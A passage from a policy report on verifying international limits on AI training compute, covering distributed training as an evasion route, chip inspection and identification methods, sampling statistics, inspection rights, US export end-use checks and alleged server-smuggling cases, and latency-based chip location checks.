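Training runs over ordinary connections are closer to what an evader would need. *DiLoCoX* (2025) described a way to train models with more than 100 billion parameters on clusters with slow links. In April 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) reported training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing internet connections between datacenters can often provide.

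*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over the public internet as of March 2026. Anyone with enough hardware could join, and at least 70 volunteers did, with about 17 contributing at a time. Each was expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200s. The volunteers' chips trained for 20 minutes, spent about 70 seconds exchanging results, and repeated the cycle, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. In INTELLECT-1, a 2024 run that trained a model one-seventh the size, the figure was about 82%.

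| Run | Where it took place | Parameters | Connection | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | Up to 14 participants, 112 H100s | 10 billion | Public internet | Chips computing about 82% of the time |
| NVIDIA test (2025) | Two datacenters | 340 billion | Fast private link | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | Up to 20 participants at a time | 72 billion | Public internet | Chips computing 94.5% of the time |
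| Google DeepMind (2026) | Four US regions | 12 billion | 2 to 5 gigabits per second | Quality equal to conventional training |

Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in a conventional cluster and released in 2023. That is impressive for a group of volunteers but far behind the best models of 2026. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per word fragment of training text), the run used

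6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 operations

This is about a thousandth of the Grok 4 estimate, but nearly half of the 10^24 limit that Scher and colleagues propose. The volunteers reached this amount with very small clusters. Eight B200s are equivalent to roughly 20 H100s and draw about 17 kilowatts with their supporting equipment. No satellite search could realistically find a site like that.

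Epoch AI estimates that training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade. It expects the main obstacle to be gathering enough chips, since developers seem able to solve the bandwidth problem.

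A state that had already hidden 100,000 chips would not face that obstacle, so the small size of volunteer projects is a poor guide to what a government could do. But none of the runs in the table joined 20 sites with thousands of chips each over ordinary connections, so Scher and Thiergart's scenario still combines two things that developers have only shown separately.

Distributed training will probably keep improving even if nobody wants to evade an agreement, because it also makes training more reliable. In a very large cluster, some chip is almost always broken, and one failure can stop the whole run. Google's *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a method that divides the chips into groups that don't wait for each other. A central program collects updates from whichever groups are ready and gives more weight to those that have processed more data.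 In a simulation with 2.4 million chips, a conventional system that could work around failures spent 40% of its time on useful training, while one with 16 separate groups spent 86%.

### More sites also mean more chances of discovery

Splitting the chips makes each site harder to recognise but gives the verifier more sites to find. Suppose each of the 20 sites has a 5% chance of exposure before the run ends, and these chances are independent. The probability that at least one comes to light is

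1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If each site had a 2% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak would be 33%, and with a 10% chance per site it would be 88%. A programme that seems fairly safe at each location can therefore be quite likely to leak somewhere.

In practice, the sites' chances of being discovered would not be independent. One government would probably run all 20 sites under the same security rules, so good rules would protect them all. A defector from the central team could reveal every location at once, while a technician at one site might know nothing about the others. Even so, inspectors who found one site could use its purchase records, staff and network connections to look for the rest.

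If an evader split a training run evenly across 20 sites, losing one would remove 5% of its chips and might not stop the run. Software like Decoupled DiLoCo can continue training when a group of chips drops out. To stop the run, the verifier would need to recognise that the site was part of a larger run and act before the other 19 sites finished.

The network links are probably a weaker clue than the people. Covenant-72B's developers measured its performance with uploads of at most 110 megabits per second, within the range of a good home connection. Sites that exchange data at regular intervals might produce a recognisable pattern, but an intelligence agency would first have to know which connections to watch amid all the ordinary traffic.

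### Efficiency shrinks the site, but the frontier keeps moving

An evader may not need 20 sites for long. At Scher and Thiergart's 2024 rates, algorithmic efficiency triples each year and computing per watt grows by a factor of 1.6, which together cut the power needed for a given capability by a factor of 4.8 a year. The following figures apply both rates to a model that initially takes 100,000 H100s to train.

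| Years later | H100s needed | Power if the state keeps its old chips | Power if it can get the newest chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 130 MW | 130 MW |
| 1 | 33,000 | 43 MW | 27 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 14 MW | 5.6 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 4.8 MW | 1.2 MW |

After two years, a state with the newest chips could train the same model at one 5.6 MW site, slightly smaller than each of the 20 sites in the original example. It would not need distributed training.

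Controlling new chips would slow the fall in required power, because a state with only its hidden stock would not benefit from better hardware, but the delay would be only about eight months. At these rates, the required power falls below 10 MW after about 1.6 years with the newest chips and 2.3 years with the old ones. Better algorithms account for most of the fall, and they can spread as published research or stolen files. Scher and Thiergart warn that automated AI research could make algorithms improve faster than threefold a year.

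The computing used in frontier training runs is growing fivefold each year, and Epoch AI found that the record for power capacity at a single AI datacenter has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. A state with a fixed number of hidden chips would quickly fall behind. After two years, a frontier run would use about 25 times as much computing, and matching it would require a project large enough for others to notice.

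Which trend matters more depends on what the verifier fears. Growth at the frontier makes it harder for a state to take the lead in AI secretly. But if the verifier is worried about a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help design a weapon, the site needed to reach it gets smaller every year, whatever the leading companies build.

An agreement that stopped large training runs would also stop the frontier from growing. A state with hidden compute would then no longer fall behind, and its algorithms could continue to improve. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether limits on AI research could slow that improvement, but they do not estimate how much time such limits would gain.

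## What can inspectors confirm about the chips inside?

Satellite images, power records and informants can lead a verifier to a building, but somebody usually has to go inside to find out which chips it holds. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates physical inspection as something governments could do today, although it takes a lot of labour and leaves gaps between visits. No AI treaty with inspectors exists yet, so the procedure below comes from proposals, which borrow heavily from export controls and nuclear arms control.

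### From the gate to the report

Inspectors start with a record of what should be in the building. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each country would have 120 days to register every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents. The register would list the chips' location, types, quantities, serial numbers and network connections, and the country would update it at least every 90 days. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a similar file for American export controls. Before the visit, the company sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, and its shipping and receiving logs. It also names the staff who will meet the inspectors, so the inspectors can check credentials at the gate.

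Even without a full record, inspectors can tell that a violation is likely if a company is supposed to have a very large number of chips at an address and the building there is plainly too small to hold them.

On arrival, some inspectors watch the exits so that nobody can carry chips out during the inspection. The others compare the building with its floor plan. IAEA inspectors do this at nuclear plants by eye, with simple measuring tools and satellite images, and sometimes with equipment that can detect underground rooms or alterations to a room. If a datacenter's outer walls enclose 6,000 square metres but the rooms on the plan add up to 5,000, the inspectors would want to see what is in the other 1,000.

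Next, inspectors count the racks. A site with 50,000 Nvidia B200s in 72-chip racks has about 700 racks, which a small team can count in a day. Inspectors then open a random selection to check that the racks are full. They can compare the total with the site's power supply and with any estimate analysts have made from its cooling equipment. The owner's equipment-management software also lists the chips, but the owner controls it, so inspectors have to check the list against the racks.

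The inspectors then read the identities of some chips and look them up in the register. If the owner cannot produce a chip that is on the register, it may be at another site. If a chip in the rack is missing from the register, the owner has not declared it. If the same identity appears in two places, at least one is a copy. Existing American records would be a weak basis for this comparison, because licence applications and export filings show what companies have shipped over the years, not what is at a site now. Avellar and Grunewald suggest requiring inventory logs, as the United States already does for foreign datacenters with standing approval to receive chips.

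Before leaving, the inspectors seal the area or install cameras to film it. Scher and Thiergart say the main purpose of counting chips and installing cameras is to ensure that declared chips do not leave their datacenters. The IAEA uses the same method at nuclear sites, with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. If a seal is intact and the camera recorded nobody opening the container, the previous count still holds.

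Seals suit chips that are in storage or switched off, but working chips break down and need replacing. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a site with 50,000 chips would replace about 225 a year, or about four a week. Cameras would have to cover the technicians' routes, and the owner would have to record every swap in the register.

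An owner could replace a live video feed with AI-generated footage. To guard against this, Avellar and Grunewald propose placing each camera in view of another and giving it a cryptographic certificate that shows which device made the recording. They also suggest copying a nuclear monitoring system that combines cameras with laser scanners, because a forger would have to fool both at once.

In their final report, the inspectors list the chips they verified, any discrepancies, and the company's explanations, and say whether somebody should go back. They support the report with photographs that include the time and location.

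### Which identity can an inspector trust?

The serial number on a label is the quickest identifier to check, but also the easiest to forge. American prosecutors allege that smugglers have shown inspectors dummy servers with copied stickers. Testing whether a server works would expose a dummy, but not a cheaper working chip with a stolen label.

An identifier inside the silicon is much harder to copy. *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, a blog post by nacicankaya, describes one such identifier, the industry-standard Electronic Chip ID. While the chip is still part of a wafer, the factory burns a number into it by blowing microscopic fuses. The number typically records the production lot, the wafer, and the chip's position on that wafer. An inspector can read it without opening the chip's package by connecting an adapter to four or five test pins on the circuit board.

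Nobody can restore a blown fuse. Someone with electrical access could blow more fuses and corrupt the number, but to set it to a number of their choice they would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam. A laboratory could then look for damage or signs of repackaging. It might also find traces of the acids used to open the package, though nacicankaya found no published test of that idea. A cheaper attack would be to alter the circuit board to make the adapter read a number from another component, so inspectors would also have to examine the board.

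The most demanding check is attestation, in which the chip proves its identity cryptographically. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's system, explains how it works. Each GPU has a unique secret key fused into its hardware and a matching certificate. The GPU combines this key with measurements of its firmware to produce a second key, which it uses to sign a report. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates back to a root certificate, then checks the signature. Copying a chip's label does not help a forger pass this check, because the forger does not have the secret key.

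A valid signature still does not prove that the chip is in the room. A dummy server could pass the inspector's request over the network to a real chip in another country and return its answer. The inspector can prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network first. Remote checks have to rely on timing instead, since a signal takes longer to travel to a distant chip and back.

Physical attacks are harder to rule out. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited access to a chip can probably defeat its attestation. Most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are nearly impossible to hide from a later inspection, so someone still has to look at the hardware. The certificates also depend on the manufacturer, which is a political problem because a Chinese verifier might not trust Nvidia's keys and an American one might not trust Huawei's.

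*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee, 2026) proposes identifying chips by the small differences that manufacturing leaves between supposedly identical ones. The manufacturer would run test programs on each chip before sale and record the results. Trusted servers would later have the chip repeat the tests, and would check the results and the response time. Chips already in use have no such record, so the method would mainly help with new ones.

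Avellar and Grunewald would read serial numbers first, then confirm with attestation from a chip that is switched on. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* likewise does not rely on seals, chip fingerprints or signing keys as the only defence. Attestation from a disconnected server, followed by a search for physical damage, is probably the strongest of these checks. It is also the slowest, so inspectors would use it on fewer chips.

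### A public commitment to TSMC's records

An unforgeable identity is only useful if the list of identities is accurate. TSMC almost certainly has a record of the identifiers on the chips it makes, according to nacicankaya, but someone inside the company could alter it to hide smuggled chips. In August 2025, Taiwanese authorities detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing process secrets, and an employee able to steal secrets might also be able to alter the record.

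The proposed remedy uses hashes, which are short codes computed from data. Changing the data even slightly produces a different hash. TSMC would compute a hash for each chip identifier, join the hashes in pairs, and hash each pair, repeating this until a single hash, called the root, remained. TSMC would publish a new root whenever it added a batch of chips, while keeping the identifiers and the size of the batch secret. If anyone later changed or deleted an entry, the record would no longer produce the published root.

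Inspectors could also check one chip without seeing the whole list. TSMC would give them the other hashes needed to compute the root from that chip's identifier. In a record of 20 million chips, that takes 25 hashes, because each step halves the number of branches. Certificate Transparency, a public log of the certificates that secure websites, uses the same structure and has recorded more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013.

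The commitment would cost almost nothing and would make later tampering obvious, but it cannot show that the original record was complete. If TSMC left a batch out before publishing the root, the root would still match the incomplete list. The author considers this far-fetched, because someone would have had to make secret chips before governments had much reason to want them. That is a good argument about existing chips, but a weaker one about future production, when a treaty would give governments a reason to want unrecorded chips.

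The record would also omit chips made in other factories and would not show where any chip went after leaving TSMC. But it could help resolve some disputes. For example, if inspectors found Huawei chips at an undeclared site, they could use the record to check whether TSMC had made them.

### How many chips to check

Reading every identity at a large site would take too long, so inspectors draw a random sample. Suppose a fraction f of the chips on the site's list is misdeclared, meaning that the chip is missing or that something else is in its place. The arithmetic is the same as for catching a forbidden run under Shavit's scheme, with f as the chance that a single draw succeeds. The chance that n independent checks find at least one misdeclared chip is

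P = 1 − (1 − f)^n

With f = 1% and n = 300, the chance that every check misses is 0.99^300, or about 4.9%, so the inspectors have about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The IAEA aims for a 90 to 95% chance of detection when it checks for missing nuclear material of the most sensitive kinds.

To have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry, inspectors need 29 random checks if 10% of the list is false, 299 if 1% is false, and about 3,000 if 0.1% is false. When the false fraction f is small, the number of checks needed is close to 3 / f.

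The formula does not depend on the size of the site, so 300 checks are as likely to detect that 1% of the chips are missing from a site with a million chips as from one with 50,000. But 1% of a million is 10,000 chips, enough for a serious training run. A verifier should therefore base the number of checks on how many missing chips would matter. Baker applies nearly the same formula to the whole world, using 10,000 chips as one possible size of violation. Among the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count, about 4,650 random checks would give a 90% chance of catching a violation that size, provided all 20.2 million were on the list.

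The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise every false chip they draw. If they recognise only half, a 1% share of misdeclared chips is as hard to detect as a 0.5% share would be with perfect recognition, and the chance of finding at least one in 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%. Inspectors also have to wait until they are on site to choose which chips to check, and then see each one promptly. Otherwise the owner could fetch the right chip from elsewhere.

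Honest mistakes can also cause mismatches. If a company replaces 0.45% of its chips each year and updates the register only every 90 days, about 0.11% of the entries will be out of date just before an update. A sample of 300 taken at that point would have a 28% chance of finding at least one mismatch, even if nobody had cheated. Chip inspectors would need a rule similar to the IAEA's. When the IAEA finds an anomaly, it normally asks for an explanation first and may count again.

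The labour looks manageable. Shavit expects one inspector to verify at least 1,000 chips a year, including their activity logs and any signs of tampering. At that pace, 300 checks would take one person less than four months, or a team of 15 about a week. Checking serial numbers alone would be much faster. Baker assumes that examining one chip puts 100 out of use for a day. On that assumption, a site with 50,000 chips would lose about 0.16% of its yearly computing to 300 checks.

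Recruitment might be harder. According to AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. This pay gap matters less for counting racks and reading identifiers, which a hardware technician can do, than for judging an AI model's capabilities.

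### Chips that are not on the list

As in Shavit's scheme, random sampling tests only the chips on the list. If an owner declares 50,000 genuine chips and keeps another 20,000 in a locked room, f is zero and the sample will show no problems. An estimate based on the cooling equipment might not reveal the extra chips either, since 70,000 is within the estimate's normal error.

Inspectors therefore also have to start with a room or a rack and check whether the chips they find there are on the list. Baker goes through the places where an owner could hide chips at a declared datacenter and suggests how to search each one.

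The simplest place to hide extra chips is among the declared servers. Inspectors can count the chips in each server room and read the identities of some, choosing them by position instead of from the list. If the 20,000 extra chips are mixed in with the other 50,000, they make up 29% of the total, and nine random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An owner could also hide chips in areas that supposedly contain none, such as offices and storerooms. Baker proposes that inspectors walk through these areas with equipment that can detect chips, and leave cameras behind. Running chips would be hard to miss, because 20,000 B200s need roughly 42 MW of power and matching cooling, but chips in boxes are much easier to overlook.

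The main defence against secret rooms is to compare the building with its floor plan, preferably starting during construction. Afterwards, cameras and microphones could pick up building work inside, and satellites could show an extension. Someone might also move chips from room to room ahead of the inspectors. Baker would have some inspectors watch the doors of rooms not yet searched and examine whatever comes out.

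Moving chips between sites takes more planning. Suppose an owner lists 10,000 chips at each of two datacenters but has secretly sent 5,000 of them to a third place. When inspectors at one site ask for a missing chip, the manager says it left for the other site yesterday, and staff there say it has not arrived.

Baker addresses this with a minimum holding period, during which a site that receives a chip may not send it on. The IAEA has a similar rule for some nuclear materials. Operators declare what they have received and keep it for a set time, and inspectors may arrive at short notice to check. The draft by Scher and colleagues achieves much the same result by requiring 14 days' notice and advance approval for transfers. An operator then can't explain a missing chip by saying it was transferred if nobody approved the transfer. The draft does allow emergency transfers that the country reports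 afterwards, and a cheat would be tempted to use that exception.

Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable because similar methods have worked well in nuclear arms control. Nobody has yet tested the system's methods together at a datacenter whose owner was trying to hide chips.

### Who can demand entry?

Sampling and searching are possible only if the host lets the inspectors in. Existing treaties give very different rights of access.

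| Arrangement | Places open to inspectors | Notice or delay | Yearly limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic nuclear safeguards | Declared nuclear facilities | At least 24 hours | Depends on the material |
| Nuclear safeguards with an Additional Protocol | Almost any location, with exceptions | 24 hours | None |
| New START (2011–2026) | Declared missile, submarine and bomber sites | Short notice | 18 for each side |
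| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspections | Any location | Up to 108 hours after the team reaches the country | None |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues, challenge inspections | Any suspected site | 24 hours after approval | 20 in each country |

More than half of the countries that have renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty have accepted an Additional Protocol, the stronger system that followed the Iraqi case. Even under the protocol, inspectors at a suspected undeclared site are at first allowed only to take environmental samples, for example by wiping a cloth over a surface. Sampling works because uranium and plutonium leave tiny particles behind. Chips leave no comparable residue, so an inspector who arrives after the owner has emptied a computer hall might find only cables and cooling pipes.

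Under New START, the United States and Russia visited only sites that the other side had declared, and used satellites to look for anything else. Inspectors can also lose access while a treaty is still in force. The two countries stopped inspections during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired.

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives the broadest formal right to inspect. Any member can request a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory. The convention's Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused takes part. Yet no country requested one in the treaty's first 25 years, probably in part because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser and might provoke a request in return.

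Scher and colleagues model their challenge inspections on those in the chemical treaty, but their Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. This is a serious weakness in an agreement meant mainly to reassure those two countries about each other. If the accuser and the accused had to abstain, as they do in the chemical treaty, neither member could object, and every request would go ahead up to the yearly limit.

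The 24-hour delay is less worrying for a large site than for a small cluster. Officials could watch a large site during that time and search people and vehicles as they leave, and nobody could quietly remove 700 racks in a day. But three servers with eight H100s each exceed the draft's limit of 16 chips and would fit in a van. If the owner heard about the request before officials arrived, the chips could be gone.

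### Military sites and trade secrets

A foreign inspector could also be a spy, and governments have refused inspections for that reason. The Soviet Union rejected them in the arms talks that led to the 1972 SALT agreements, but accepted them in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Later treaties reduced the risk with detailed rules. Under START I, the host typically escorted the inspectors, controlled their travel, and supplied or checked their equipment. The inspectors could then test the equipment to check that nobody had sabotaged it.

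Baker argues that countries could probably accept disclosing the locations of datacenters, since the two superpowers were able to tell each other where their nuclear weapons bases were. That seems reasonable, but the comparison is weaker when inspectors connect a device to a server. A malicious device might be able to copy an AI model or customers' data, whereas an inspector who measures a missile cannot leave with a copy of it.

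One response is to examine the chips somewhere else. Shavit suggests that owners could remove storage drives and other sensitive parts before sending selected servers to a neutral site. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which the verifier names a chip and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship it to a nearby embassy or consulate. The short deadline makes it harder to first bring the chip back from another country. Spare chips could keep the owner's servers running while the chip is away. Both methods protect secrets well, but they can only test chips that are already on the list, so they would miss the 20,000 chips in the locked room.

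If inspectors go inside, the agreement can limit what they see, take away and report. Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors from taking data or storage devices out of facilities where they oversee training, and would let them report only what is relevant to the agreement after a challenge inspection. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes that no confidential data leave the site, even in encrypted form. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets hosts cover sensitive equipment and log off computers before inspectors enter a room. An AI agreement could not copy that rule unchanged, because the computers are what inspectors come to see. It would have to specify which parts the host must uncover, such as the racks, the chips' labels and the test pins, and which screens and documents can stay hidden.

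Inspectors can confirm which chips are present without learning what those chips compute. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) studies power meters as a way to learn what chips compute, so far using simulated data.

Military and intelligence sites are the hardest case. Some have more than 16 H100-equivalents for work unrelated to AI, and their owners may want no monitoring at all. Scher and colleagues would allow more automated checks there, with less physical access for foreigners and stricter security. They acknowledge that the agreement could suffer if countries saw these exceptions as unfair. This approach would also give inspectors the least access at the sites where a government could most easily hide a forbidden project.

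One possible compromise is to monitor the site from outside the fence. At a few missile factories, the United States and the Soviet Union each had about 30 monitors living nearby. They stayed outside the factories and checked everything leaving that was large enough to contain a banned missile. AI chips would be harder to catch this way because they fit in a briefcase. Watching the gate would also not show how many chips were already inside. Without at least one count indoors, a cautious verifier would have to assume that all the site's power could be running AI chips.

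## What have checks on exported chips found in practice?

American officials already visit foreign buyers to check whether AI chips and other controlled goods are at the locations listed in the export paperwork. These visits, called end-use checks, are the closest thing to real chip inspections. In the best-documented case, prosecutors allege that smugglers set out thousands of fake servers to show the inspectors.

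### How an end-use check works

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, enforces export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses. It makes two kinds of visit, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency. A pre-licence check tests whether the buyer is reliable before BIS decides whether to permit a sale. A post-shipment verification tests whether the buyer is keeping to the licence after the goods have shipped.

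The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement of Russia and Belarus Export Controls* (2026) describes the steps of a check. A specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky sales and proposes a visit. BIS then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an officer arranges a date with the help of the US embassy. At the site, the officer looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends a rating. The rating is "favourable" if the buyer is complying and "unfavourable" if there are signs of a violation, such as goods that have gone elsewhere. It is "unverified" if the officer could not finish the check, perhaps because the company refused entry or was not at its address.

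The auditors looked at 676 checks from the 2022 and 2023 fiscal years that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. Officers had rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS replied that almost 20% of the checks were rated unfavourable or unverified, which it took as proof that the checks work. But officers found signs of a violation in fewer than 6%, and could not reach a conclusion in about 14%. BIS also picks sales that already look suspicious, so these figures don't measure how common violations are across all sales.

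A favourable rating can also be based on little evidence. The auditors examined 157 files, most of them for checks rated unfavourable or unverified, and found that 111 lacked shipping records or other supporting documents in BIS's central system. For seven, staff could not find any documents. Follow-up was also slow. BIS is supposed to put a company on an internal watch list within days of an unverified check, but in one case it took 706 days. Probably few of these checks involved AI chips, but BIS follows the same steps when it checks chips.

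### Twelve officers abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before a licence decision. Officers stationed abroad carried out about 88% of the checks. BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President’s Budget Request* (2025) put the number of these officers at 12, so each would have made about 135 checks that year, or roughly one every two working days. The checks cover everything BIS regulates, including aircraft parts and laboratory equipment as well as chips.

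In the budget request, BIS called 12 officers "far too few" and asked for 18 more. It wants another 40 for the 2027 fiscal year, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. Congress has provided some extra money, but Peters (2026), the bureau's head of export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in February that resources were still "spread thin" and that violators exploit the small number of staff.

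BIS needs the Chinese government's cooperation to carry out a check in China. In October 2022 it adopted a policy of putting companies on its Unverified List, which restricts their access to American goods, if their government prevented a check for 60 days. By December China had become more receptive, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Sees Surge in Completed End-Use Checks in China* (2023). Some 15 months after the change, BIS had completed over 130 checks there, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024). BIS got this access by threatening to restrict companies' supplies, which works only as long as they want American goods.

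Checks in China are of little use against smuggling, because an end-use check starts from a recorded sale and a smuggled chip has no recorded Chinese buyer. An officer instead visits the company that bought the chip legally, often in Southeast Asia. Erich Grunewald, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, says a shell company in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. An officer who arrives afterwards may find nobody to inspect. Shipments range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

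Singapore was the only Southeast Asian city among the ten where BIS had officers in 2025. BIS had 12 officers across those cities, so Singapore had at most three.

### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send American-made AI servers to China without a licence. One was a co-founder and board member of the server maker Super Micro, another was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and the third was an outside broker. The details below are from the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The department stresses that these are accusations and that the defendants are innocent unless a court finds otherwise.

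According to the prosecutors, a company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and used false documents to pose as their final user. Many of the servers went from the United States through Taiwan to Southeast Asia, where a logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The prosecutors say that at least $510 million worth reached China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, including its share of the server, that would be about 13,000 chips, enough for a datacenter of more than 10 MW.

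Super Micro's own compliance staff came to audit the servers in August 2025, and the Commerce Department later came to inspect them. For both visits, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replicas. Before the Commerce visit, the broker and an associate allegedly moved labels and serial number stickers onto some of the replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded this work. The Justice Department does not say how either inspection ended, so the case does not show that the replicas fooled the inspectors.

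If the allegations are true, counting boxes and labels would not have exposed the replicas, but switching on a few servers would have. Even a perfect inspection at the August audit would have revealed the loss too late to prevent it, because the $510 million of shipments had taken place about three months earlier.

Inspectors could also have asked why so many expensive servers were in a warehouse. At the same assumed price, $2.5 billion buys about 62,000 chips, which would draw around 80 MW if they were H100s. A company using them would need a large datacenter, or space in someone else's. Before inspectors traveled, an analyst could check satellite images and electricity records, which could help show whether the company had one.

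The case also shows a weakness in chip-tracking proposals that rely on sellers to watch their customers. The accused include a senior executive of the seller, who allegedly helped deceive its compliance staff.

### A blocked inspection and a blocked sale

Megaspeed, a Singapore datacenter company, was a major Nvidia customer. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia's general counsel had stopped sales to Megaspeed after Megaspeed blocked some efforts to inspect shipments (The Korea Times, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* dates the halt to June 2025. Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China, but was still investigating. The Justice Department is also investigating, and Megaspeed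 says it complies with export law.

Refusing an inspection therefore had consequences, even without proof of smuggling. But cutting off future sales did not help locate the chips Megaspeed already had. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records Senator Elizabeth Warren accusing Huang of lying when he said he had counted every one of them, because some had reportedly turned up in Shanghai. The count and the reports could both be accurate if those chips moved after the count.

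Nvidia was also a poor choice of inspector because it earned money from the customer it was checking. In November 2025, five months after the no-sale decision, Huang said publicly that the company had found no diversion of its chips. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged at the 2026 hearing that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He also testified that he had not told Nvidia's board or the government about his personal relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

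Another case shows the advantage of checking before delivery. Later in March 2026, prosecutors charged three more people with conspiring to send Nvidia-equipped servers to China through a Thai company. CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case Linked To Supermicro Servers* reports Nvidia's claim that the would-be smugglers failed its vetting and received no chips from it. A buyer Nvidia rejects can try a reseller, but turning down a doubtful buyer is much easier than finding the chips later. Even so, pre-licence checks made up only 3% of BIS's checks in 2025.

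### Can the chips report where they are?

Software can check a chip's location more often than 12 officers can. The usual method measures how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a request, the chip replies with cryptographic proof of its identity, and the server times the exchange:

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

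Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server in Kuala Lumpur messages a chip and gets a reply within 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 km of the server. It could be in Singapore but not in Shanghai, about 3,700 km away, because a reply from there would take at least 37 milliseconds. An owner can make the chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make the signal travel faster.

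A chip that is off or disconnected does not reply, and the replicas in the Super Micro case could not have replied either. One chip that doesn't reply may be broken, but thousands at one address would be a reason to send an inspector.

Nvidia's version, Fleet Intelligence, began as software that customers could choose to install, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Now that Nvidia is making it compulsory for overseas neoclouds, which are companies that rent out AI computing, BIS will be able to use the results in its audits. Nvidia has not announced any penalties for failing to comply, TechRadar notes. The announced requirement also covers only neoclouds, so a smuggler could pose as another kind of customer.

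The Chip Security Act would turn a voluntary company policy into a legal duty. Under the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that companies export, re-export or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism could be location software or periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice, so an owner could prepare for them, which is a serious concern given the Super Micro allegations.

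The industry disagrees about whether the technology is ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements untested and potentially unworkable. But Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him they could comply. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify their licences before they could connect.

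The Act would become law through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for the last half century, as Eastland notes. If Congress passes the bill in December 2026 and keeps the Act's one-year deadline, the requirement might not take effect until late 2027. It would not apply to most chips already abroad unless someone re-exported or transferred them.

### Licences for the Gulf, and chips that never move

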